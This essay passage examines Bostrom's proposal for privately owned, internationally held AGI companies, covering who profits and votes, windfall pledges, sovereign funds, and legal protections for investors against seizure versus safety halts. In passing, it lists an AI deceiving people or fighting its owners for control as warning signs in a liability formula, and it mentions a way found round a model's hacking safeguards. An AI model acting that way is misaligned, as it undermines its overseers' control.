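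Pension funds extend ownership to people who would never buy shares, though mostly to those with formal jobs and in proportion to their pay. A state investment fund can cover a whole population. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke put Norway's fund at $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian, and China's two funds at about $3.5 trillion together, or roughly $2,500 per person. Such funds would widen ownership most in countries that already have large savings. The average adult in sub-Saharan Africa has a fifth of the world's average wealth, and no country there has a fund on that scale.

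Charities could do much more for the poorest people. If a charity owned 10% of AGI Corp and gave its $100 billion a year to the poorest half of the world's adults, each would receive about $36, five times what they would earn from their own shares. This depends on the charity holding a large stake and choosing to spend the income on them.

Competition could matter more than either. When several companies sell similar products, some of the profit a monopolist would have made goes to customers as lower prices. Suppose competition cuts the profit from $1 trillion to $200 billion, and customers save the other $800 billion in proportion to their incomes. The poorest half of adults receive 8% of world income, so they would save about $23 each. The richest 1% receive about 20% of income. Counting both savings and dividends, they would get about 23% of the total on WID.world's figures, slightly less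 than in the national project. So Bostrom's conclusion can hold on the second measure, but only if there are several companies, in which case a cautious developer has less room to pause. A state project could also choose to sell its products cheaply.

Bostrom also considers a future so rich that unequal ownership would hardly matter. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, each person alive could have 10 solar systems. He does not rest his case on this possibility, because the resources might not be available, generous people might become less generous, and many people care about having more than others, however much they have.

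A worse possibility is that AGI makes the distribution of wealth permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that once AI does all the work, including founding businesses, nobody can get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good investment advice, so every fortune would grow at the same rate and the people who owned AI shares at the transition would stay ahead forever. The essay gives eight reasons to doubt this, and finds it fairly likely that democratic governments would tax the fortunes away. That seems right if governments still have power over the owners, which is another reason to care about who controls the companies as well as who profits from them.

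### Who casts the votes

Bostrom intends his Gini comparison to cover influence as well as money. But people who own shares through a fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. In a footnote, Bostrom cites a 2017 study by Fichtner and colleagues, which found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together controlled about 25% of the votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The percentage may have changed since. Many shareholders don't vote, which increases the three managers' share of the votes cast. If 30% of votes went unused, the three would cast about 36% of the rest.

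Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate decisions to a few people. The comparison is only partly convincing, because citizens have one vote each and can dismiss a representative at the next election, while a saver can only move her money elsewhere, if her employer's pension plan allows it. The manager's power also depends on the amount invested rather than on how many savers agree. Some funds offer "pass-through voting", which lets savers decide how the manager votes their shares. That would help, although rich savers would still have more votes than poor ones, and founders whose shares carry extra votes could outvote them all.

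### The reward for early investors

The comparison so far ignores the price buyers pay for a share. That price already reflects the profits investors expect, so most of the gain goes to people who bought before it rose. Wei Dai, who devised an early scheme for digital money, based a moral objection on this in a comment on Bostrom's paper. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, and the company later listed at about $1.5 trillion.

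Early shareholders gained less than the 1,500-fold rise in Anthropic's value, because the company issued many new shares along the way. But anyone who bought at the listing cannot expect another 1,500-fold rise, which would take the company's value above $2,000 trillion, about four times all the personal wealth in the 56 markets UBS covers.

Dai refused because he thought that starting another AI company made a catastrophe more likely, and he did not want his name to suggest otherwise. The investment also would not have given him any control because, as he remembered it, the money would have gone through a vehicle whose manager held the votes. He objected that the OGI model would legitimise enormous wealth or influence for founders and early investors who, in his view, had increased the danger to everyone. He found this hard to accept, on grounds of fairness and because of the incentives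 it creates, and he criticised the paper for ignoring it.

Another commenter replied that one person's investment was too small to matter, and that Dai could have invested and criticised the company publicly. A third disagreed, arguing that early money is harder to replace and that much of Anthropic's first staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. He added that an investor who campaigns for strict regulation risks a large part of his fortune, the same conflict of interest that officials with shares in AGI Corp would face.

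Bostrom asked whether AI companies should face a different standard from the rest of the economy, where financial rewards have little to do with reducing catastrophic risk. He suggested a presumption against later confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Society could instead praise these people less, and governments could tax them more, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP.

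This reply deals only with past investments. A rule that Congress passes today is not retroactive for someone who invests tomorrow, and Dai's complaint about incentives applies to that person too. The tax is also very small. Someone who gained $1.5 trillion would pay an extra $50 billion, or about 3% of the gain, and no shareholder in Anthropic could have come close to the $1 trillion threshold. Bostrom meant the numbers only as examples. He accepts much heavier taxes as long as they do not approach 100%, but he does not say at what point redistribution becomes confiscation.

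Dai's objection is also incomplete, because he does not say who should receive the money instead or who would decide which founders had raised the risk. Anthropic's founders would presumably answer that they lowered it. A government that nationalised the companies would normally have to compensate the same shareholders, so the objection does not clearly favour a state project.

One commenter proposed making AI companies pay for dangerous behaviour as it happens, using a formula from the economist Robin Hanson. The damages are D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to victims and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, such as an AI that improved itself, deceived people or fought its owners for control. Lawmakers choose the constants M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. If M and H are $1 billion each, F is 2 and five warning signs contributed, the company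 owes $64 billion. The rule would reduce reckless investors' returns without taking anything retroactively. It works only if the company can pay, so the commenter suggested that the law might require insurance. It also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

### Promising the money in advance

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. The promise costs almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, but if the company earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $1 trillion. Because the owners agree beforehand, the clause avoids Bostrom's concern about retroactive confiscation, and the money can go to people in any country.

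A company's promise to share its profits is hard to enforce, because by the time the promise matters, the company will be among the most powerful organisations in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI once capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with further profits going to its nonprofit, and then moved to drop the cap. A company may also fear being the only one to give its money away. One LessWrong reader suggested that the largest owners sign a contract that takes effect only if the others sign too.

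A month before its listing, Anthropic made a related commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. A tenfold rise would allow a total of 15% if each step starts from the previous one, or 41% if every step is half of the original baseline. The fund may make large donations or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts.

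At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, the company counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including its founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' gifts. That is a large amount by the standards of corporate giving, but the public has no right to the money because Anthropic wholly owns the fund and the board has discretion over the increases.

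### Public funds that own AI shares

A government can instead hold AI shares for its citizens and pay them dividends or spend the income on public services. Bostrom cites several proposals from 2025 that fit his model, including Epstein's for sovereign wealth funds devoted to advanced AI. Barnard and Hillebrandt propose that governments borrow to invest. If a government borrows $100 billion at 4% and the shares return 10%, it gains $6 billion a year, but if the shares lose half their value, taxpayers owe $50 billion more than the fund is worth.

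Countries without a leading AI company have fewer ways to share in AI's gains. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a permanent British fund that would take a stake or royalty when public data, research or investment helps a company succeed. It cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of respondents expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7% expected a fair distribution. Malaysia's government is also studying a fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, but has not said how it would pay for one. It already makes foreign AI investors contribute to infrastructure and training. Negotiating such contributions may be more realistic for Malaysia than obtaining a large stake in an American developer.

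The American proposals are much bigger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that six companies each give the government 5% of their shares, worth a combined $800 billion or so. Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would gradually sell its shares and disappear. They calculate that selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices rose 10% a year, and they want a permanent fund like Norway's. Yet a permanent fund of $800 billion that paid out 4% a year would give each American only about $93 a year. Companies may also expect something in return for their shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation.

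Senator Sanders proposed a 50% stake, ten times Altman's. Under his bill, AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would hand over the stake as a one-time tax paid in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the bill as a way to give the public direct ownership. A $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,000 for each American. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of survey respondents supported giving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Roll Call nevertheless thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

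The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that a seven-member commission would hold the fund's voting shares under the bill. The commission would vote on Americans' behalf, and its votes could decide most questions at the largest AI companies. Dividends from the fund's half of the stock would go only to Americans, as the gains would in a national project. Foreign shareholders would lose half of their holdings and receive no dividend from the fund, which is the kind of loss that Bostrom wants governments to promise never to impose.

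## Protecting investors without disarming the regulator

A government can easily promise to leave AGI Corp alone while the company is losing money. Keeping the promise gets harder if the company becomes extremely valuable, and investors know this when they decide whether to buy. If they think AGI Corp has a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, they would value it at $2 trillion. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the government would seize a successful company without paying, they would value it at only $1 trillion. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the government gains today from a promise it will be tempted to break later.

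The host government must still be able to halt a dangerous system, even though a halt can cost shareholders as much as a seizure. So the guarantee should protect investors against seizure but not against a halt. In principle the two are easy to tell apart, because after a seizure the government has the company's models and computers and can profit from them, whereas after a halt nobody runs the models. But a government could also halt a system and then offer to let it run again in return for shares in the company.

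### From pledges to offshore data centres

The easiest safeguard on Bostrom's list is a public pledge by American and other leaders to respect the company's property rights and independence, made when the company is founded and repeated periodically. He would prefer laws and treaties, but thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. Pledges offer little protection, since a new president can ignore a predecessor's. A statute is firmer, though a later Congress can repeal it.

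A contract can offer investors more protection. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), investors had taken over failing savings banks because regulators promised them favourable accounting rules, which Congress later abolished. The Supreme Court left Congress free to change the rules but held the government liable for breaking its contracts. A similar contract with AGI Corp could let the government do whatever it thought necessary and still compensate investors if it seized the company. The contract would have to define seizure narrowly, because compensating investors for every change in the law would make each new safety rule expensive.

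Bostrom also suggests copying the oil and mining companies that work in unstable countries. These companies often own a project through a holding company in a third country that has an investment treaty with the host, so that they can take the host to international arbitration. ConocoPhillips held its Venezuelan oil projects through Dutch companies. Venezuela took the projects in 2007, and arbitrators awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in 2019. The company then had to pursue Venezuelan assets through foreign courts. This approach would help few of AGI Corp's likely shareholders, because the United States has no treaty that lets investors from Japan, China, Britain or most of western Europe start such an arbitration against it.

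Placing data centres and copies of the models abroad protects investors more directly. If half of AGI Corp's computers were in five other countries, a US government that seized the company would get only the American half, and the foreign half might keep operating as a competitor. But this also makes a safety halt harder to enforce. American officials could still order the company's directors to shut down every computer, but if the staff abroad refused and their governments backed them, the officials could not cut the power themselves. Every extra copy of a model also gives thieves another place to steal it from. And the US government can use export controls to forbid the move, so the company would have to move its assets while relations were still good.

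Bostrom hopes that influential shareholders will resist confiscation. Multinationals sometimes seek similar protection by bringing in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries where the law is uncertain. Bostrom also warns that a company owned only by private investors may provoke resentment, so he would like states, pension funds or even an entity controlled by the United Nations to own part of it.

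### Nine countries with keys

Bostrom's most unusual safeguard would let foreign countries jointly shut down the American data centres. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key, a secret code that lets it sign messages nobody else can forge. The data centres would run only while they kept receiving signed messages from at least N countries. At least M − N + 1 countries would have to withhold their messages to stop them.

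Suppose that nine countries hold keys and the machines need four signatures to run. The machines keep running if five countries refuse to sign, but stop if six do. No single country can extract concessions from the company by threatening a shutdown, but any six can shut it down until they are satisfied that the US government is respecting their rights.

The threshold also determines how often the machines stop by accident. If each country has an independent 5% chance of failing to send a message on time, the chance that at least six fail at once is about one in 870,000. If two missing signatures were enough to stop the machines, the chance of an accident would be about 7%.

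Whether the scheme deters a seizure depends on who the nine countries are. A US government that had taken AGI Corp would need only four of them to keep signing. If the nine included Japan, South Korea, Poland and Estonia, which all rely on American military protection, Washington could probably get its four signatures. The scheme also fails if the government, once it controls the building, can remove the check from the machines or copy the models to machines without it.

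The keys have one clear advantage over foreign data centres. They can be used to stop the machines but not to force anyone to run them, so the host government's regulator keeps all its power to order a halt. The danger is that six countries might use their keys for another purpose, such as demanding lower prices.

### The Fifth Amendment against treaties

In the appendix he added by version 1.11, Bostrom argues that American property law may protect foreign investors better than a treaty would. If Congress passes a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the statute and offer the other country no remedy. Some treaties also have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Congress cannot repeal that rule by ordinary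 statute, though Bostrom accepts that a constitutional amendment could.

His main example of a broken agreement comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate fully on atomic energy and to continue after the war unless both sides chose to stop. In 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

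This example is weaker evidence against treaties than it looks, because the Senate never ratified the wartime agreements and most of Congress did not know about them. But the McMahon Act supports Bostrom's argument in a way he does not mention. It gave the US government ownership of all fissionable material in the country and revoked private patents on atomic weapons, and it required the government to pay the owners just compensation. Congress thus recognised a duty to pay people for their property, but it gave Britain nothing for the wartime promise.

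Bostrom also cites the 1868 treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The United States seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux under the Fifth Amendment. The land had been worth about $17 million in 1877, and a century of interest raised the award above $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. The Fifth Amendment eventually led to an offer of compensation, but it did not prevent the seizure or return the land.

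Bostrom cites the gold-clause cases as a rare exception to the protection of property. Many American contracts and bonds let creditors demand payment in gold until Congress cancelled those clauses in 1933. Bostrom writes that the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation by five votes to four in *Perry v. United States* (1935) because Congress controls the currency, but that describes the companion case on private contracts, *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*. Perry owned a $10,000 government bond and demanded $16,931.25 for it. The Court held that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but it awarded Perry nothing extra because he had not shown a loss. Later that year Congress barred such claims.

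The actual outcome should worry investors more than Bostrom's version, since the government broke its promise unlawfully and still paid nothing. Something similar happened during the 2008 financial crisis, when the government demanded almost 80% of the insurance company AIG as a condition of an $85 billion rescue loan. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the demand was illegal but awarded no damages, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court dismissed the claim because it belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. A foreign investor in AGI Corp could face the same obstacle if the board, under government pressure, chose not to sue.

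Foreigners have rights under the Fifth Amendment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1931 for a Russian company whose ships the United States had requisitioned. But Congress lets foreigners bring such claims in the Court of Federal Claims only if Americans have a similar right to sue the foreigners' own governments.

Emergency powers leave a much larger gap in investors' protection. A 1977 law lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze property that foreigners hold in the United States, and courts have generally not required the government to compensate the owners. George Paradissiotis, a Cypriot whom the US Treasury had linked to the Libyan government, held options to buy shares in an American energy company. Sanctions prevented him from using the options before they expired, and in 2002 a federal appeals court held that the government owed him nothing. In wartime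 the government can also confiscate enemy property. During the First World War, American officials seized the German-owned Bayer company in New York and auctioned it for $5.3 million.

Bostrom mentions these emergency laws and notes that owners can often have a judge review officials' actions or get compensation later. Even so, a Chinese state fund that owned 20% of AGI Corp might nominally keep its shares for decades without being able to vote them, sell them or collect dividends. American property law therefore gives a Canadian pension fund good reason to invest, but gives the rival powers Bostrom most wants to reassure much less.

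The compensation rule makes open nationalisation very expensive. Buying all of Anthropic at its listing price would cost about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending. This may encourage officials to use cheaper methods, such as taxes, which courts very rarely treat as takings. Senator Sanders designed his 50% stake as a tax paid in stock.

### When the government must pay for a halt

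The government has to pay if it takes physical possession of someone's property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that farmers had to hand over. The rule would presumably apply to a data centre too.

If a rule only restricts what owners may do, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had prevented the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The justices weighed how much money the owners lost, how far the rule upset their reasonable expectations when they invested, and what kind of action the government had taken. They decided the city owed nothing, partly because the owners could still run the station at a profit.

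Suppose the US government bans the release of one AGI Corp model for six months while experts test it, and the company loses $20 billion of its $1 trillion value. A claim for compensation would almost certainly fail. The loss is 2%, the purpose is public safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation.

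Suppose the government permanently forbids AGI Corp to train anything more advanced, and the company's value falls from $1 trillion to $200 billion. It would probably lose a suit for compensation in this case too. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in a residential area without compensation, although one owner said his land had fallen in value from $800,000 to $60,000, a loss of more than 92%. The Court is stricter with the government when a regulation makes land completely worthless, but it has warned owners of other property that new rules may destroy its value, and a trained AI model is more like that other property than like land.

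If officials halted the model as unsafe and then ran it themselves in a government laboratory, the company would have a far stronger claim, because the government would be using the company's property as well as restricting it.

American law therefore gives regulators a great deal of freedom by default, but the promises in the OGI model could reduce it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned trade secrets that pesticide companies had submitted to federal regulators. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for such data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking, because the guarantee had given companies an expectation that they could reasonably rely on when investing. It found no taking for data submitted without the guarantee.

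Arbitrators reasoned similarly in a case under the North American Free Trade Agreement. California banned the petrol additive MTBE because it was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, one of the additive's ingredients, claimed about $970 million from the United States. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2005. They held that a non-discriminatory rule, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate in that way. California had made Methanex no such promise, but AGI Corp's investors would have many promises to cite.

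How much investor protections constrain the regulator depends on their wording. Bostrom's promises against nationalisation, punitive taxes and forced sales would still let a regulator halt training for safety reasons. The vaguer pledge to respect the company's independence is riskier, because a lawyer could argue that an order to stop training violates it. Even an official who expects to win in court may hesitate if the company threatens to claim $800 billion.

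A safer guarantee would give investors nothing for a halt on safety grounds, however much they lose, but compensate them fully if the government or anyone it favours later uses what the company had to stop using. The law could also require officials to give written reasons for a halt, let a judge review those reasons, and bar the agency that orders halts from holding or negotiating for shares. These limits would slow the regulator a little, but the agency could halt first and give its reasons within a fixed number of days.

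### How far defence contractors are a precedent

American defence companies attract private investors despite close government supervision. Bostrom says they have protected themselves fairly successfully against de facto expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories over politically important districts. He doubts that AGI companies could protect themselves as effectively. They may earn much larger profits, and they will employ few people for their size. The public will also blame them for destroying jobs elsewhere. Lockheed Martin employs about 120,000 people and is worth a little over $100 billion. At that ratio, a $1.5 trillion AI company would employ well over a million people.

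Defence companies are good evidence that investors will tolerate close supervision, but weak evidence that they will tolerate a regulator who may ban the product. A weapons maker accepts the government's demands because the government buys most of what it sells. Those demands mainly concern secrecy, quality and delivery, and the Pentagon has little reason to prevent the development of a weapon it has ordered. An AGI company would sell mostly to businesses and the public, and the most important order it could receive would be not to sell at all.

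Even defence contractors' shareholders have less security than they once did. In January 2026 President Trump signed an executive order against dividends and share buybacks at contractors that the Pentagon judges to be underperforming. Shareholders would still own their shares, but officials would have a say in whether the companies could pay them.

### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

The US government began taking stakes in companies outside any financial crisis. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and became its largest shareholder. The following month the government acquired about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The money came from grants that officials had already awarded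 to Intel but not yet paid. Those grants had not originally required Intel to give up shares, so its other shareholders had reason to feel that the terms had changed.

The government also acquired a golden share in US Steel, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in June 2025. The president can use it to veto steps such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. A few months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. Officials had justified the golden share on national security grounds, but they soon used their influence to protect local jobs. A government with a golden share in an AI company might likewise use a veto meant for safety to win votes.

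Trump extended the idea to AI in June 2026, telling reporters that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By early July, Altman was floating his plan for 5% stakes (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME later asked Trump whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might".

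On 12 June, a week after Trump's remarks to reporters, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without permission. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

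The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that someone had found a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. It considered the flaw minor and said that other public models could do the same things. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government published too little for outsiders to judge whether it was.

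The warning may have come from one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government credited the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. If so, at least one big investor spoke up about a danger despite the risk to its shares. Amazon also resells Anthropic's models and develops its own, so its reasons may have been mixed.

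The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted them four days later. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. They also report doubts about whether export-control law covers access to an AI model. With an uncertain legal basis, investors cannot predict what officials will do, and officials cannot be sure that a judge will support them in a real emergency.

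Anthropic would have had a poor case for compensation because the halt lasted only 18 days, officials gave a security reason, and the government had never promised not to interfere with the models. OpenAI had even weaker grounds to sue. It agreed to the government's request to release its GPT-5.6 Sol model first to a small group of partners the administration had approved, so there was no order to challenge. OpenAI did say that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

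The halt did not seem to frighten investors much. Anthropic's last funding round before the halt valued it at $965 billion, and five months afterward it went public at a valuation about 55% higher. The company also grew and raised new money in between, so the valuation might have been higher without the government's intervention. But the episode shows that a company can suffer a sudden, badly explained halt to its best products and still sell shares to the public on a record scale. Investors may need less protection from regulators than the OGI model assumes.

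Gradual seizure is harder to guard against. The talk of stakes and the halt of Fable 5 may have been unrelated, but they came within a week of each other and from the same administration. A company that needs officials to approve its next model will find it hard to refuse them 5% of its shares. If it hands the shares over "voluntarily", its investors will struggle to claim that the government took anything.

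### Guarantees in China

The LessWrong reader who doubted that the model could work in China also pointed to interference by the state and the Communist Party in law and business, and the record supports him. In July 2021 China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects. The New York shares of TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring firms, fell by about 70% in a day, although the government had not seized anything. Investors in many Chinese technology firms own shares in a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with the Chinese business, rather than the Chinese business itself, so they have little protection if Beijing decides that the contracts are invalid.

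Bostrom replies that a Chinese company counts as an example of his model only if foreign investors can reasonably rely on their rights, which leaves open how China could give them that assurance. He thinks such a company might be more attractive than a Chinese state project, but says he is especially uncertain about Chinese politics.

The American guarantee is stronger than China's mainly because judges can overrule the president. When Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months and he gave them back. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon in 2026 after the defence secretary moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk by suing the Chinese military.

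In either country, the government's reputation as a borrower is weak evidence of whether it would seize AGI. Investors all over the world still lend to the US government, which suggests that they trust its word. But it borrows constantly, and cheating its lenders would make it harder to borrow again. It would need to seize AGI only once, and might expect to become so rich that it would never need foreign investors again.

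Shared keys and foreign data centres do not depend on honest judges, so they would be most useful to investors in a Chinese company. However, Beijing would have to permit them, and letting foreigners switch off China's most important computers would mean giving up more control than ordinary property law requires.

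## Foreign shareholders and rivalry between states

Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholding will also calm relations between states. He argues that a rival government able to buy part of AGI Corp would have less reason to race against the company, sabotage it or resent its host country. China might well pursue its own AGI even if it owned a large part of AGI Corp, but he thinks it would have a stronger reason to do so if the United States ran a state project or left the work to a company that outsiders could not buy into.

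Shares could reduce rivalry through profit, votes or the personal interests of elites. A state that collects part of the profit loses less if the American company reaches AGI first. A state with votes has some say in what the company builds and sells. A rival's officials and business leaders would lose money from an attack on the company if they owned shares themselves. Any one of these can exist without the others. A state's investment fund might own billions of dollars of non-voting shares, for example, while the people who decide on war own none.

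### What state funds own today

Funds from the Gulf and Singapore already own parts of the leading American developers. The most active is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the emirate's deputy ruler and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX co-led OpenAI's March 2026 round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that MGX joined OpenAI's next round in November. According to Sina's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* (2026), an Emirati group including MGX was expected to be that round's largest investor, contributing several billion dollars.

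MGX has also invested in two of OpenAI's competitors, xAI in January 2026 and Anthropic in February and May, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Abu Dhabi has spread its money over several competing AI developers, as Bostrom advises.

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic since 2025 and owns about 1% of it, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’* reports that the stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price and that GIC plans to keep it. Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, also owns shares in Anthropic (Singh, *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*) and took part in OpenAI's March funding round (The Paypers, *OpenAI closes USD 122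 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*).

Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. The fund sees large language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks, according to a source in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* notes that the fund did not disclose how much it invested. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and expected to receive SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

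The funds' voting rights are mostly unknown. Anthropic has both voting and non-voting shares, and its prospectus does not name most holders of less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the prospectus which kind GIC or MGX owns. The difference may not matter much, because thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the founders will largely run the company through their own special class of shares. OpenAI is still unlisted, so it has to publish much less.

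None of these investors comes from a country that Washington treats as a rival, so their holdings are poor evidence of how owning shares would affect Chinese policy. The UAE is the closest test because it has the money to pursue AI by itself, and it continues to do so. It develops its own models, such as the Falcon series, and is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses. It obtained American chips through an agreement between governments in 2025, after promising to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Shares seem to be one part of its national AI programme and have not replaced the rest.

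### How Washington can leave the profit and take the votes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury secretary, that examines foreign investments for threats to national security. It can review any purchase that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review much smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the leading AI developers are very probably among these companies. It can review these smaller stakes only if the investor gets a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, access to technical information that is not public, or a say in important decisions other than by voting its shares.

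The committee has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation. If it finds a danger, it can negotiate conditions with the parties, which may cap the foreign holding, limit the investor's votes or deny it access to the company's technology. It can also refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit the investment and can order an investor to sell what it has already bought. Courts do not review his judgment of the danger, but in 2014 an appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a navy site in Oregon had a right to see the unclassified evidence.

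All this would normally not apply to someone in Shanghai who managed to buy a few Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq and voted them, but it would almost certainly apply to a Chinese state fund that wanted 20% of AGI Corp, the limit Bostrom suggests for one country.

Foreign investors sometimes give up their votes to get a purchase approved. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company G42 switched to non-voting shares in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips, while CFIUS was examining its purchase. CFIUS cleared the purchase in March 2025. President Trump made this bargain explicit in a memorandum he signed in February 2025. In it, he welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, meaning shares without votes, board seats or access to private technology, but promised to restrict investors linked to China in fields that include AI.

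The Pentagon has stricter rules for contractors that handle secrets. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner gives nearly all its voting power to American citizens approved by the US government but keeps the profit. Italy's Leonardo, whose largest shareholder is the Italian state, owned the American contractor DRS for years under such an agreement. Leonardo evidently thought the profit was worth having even without most of the votes, but Italy is an American ally and had no reason to fear what DRS made.

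A foreign shareholder in AGI Corp could therefore keep all its profit but lose nearly all its influence, and the rival that most needs reassurance would be the most likely to lose that influence. Bostrom accepts that investors from countries on bad terms with the United States may need special waivers. A waiver for a Chinese state fund would require the US government to let the fund acquire votes in the country's most sensitive company, which is roughly what CFIUS exists to prevent.

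Investors can have influence without votes, though. In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said he wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf, but warned that the hope of more money in later rounds would give those investors some soft power. A company that must raise tens of billions every year has good reason to keep its largest backer happy. This kind of influence is more useful to a rich partner like the UAE than to China, whose money American companies can hardly accept.

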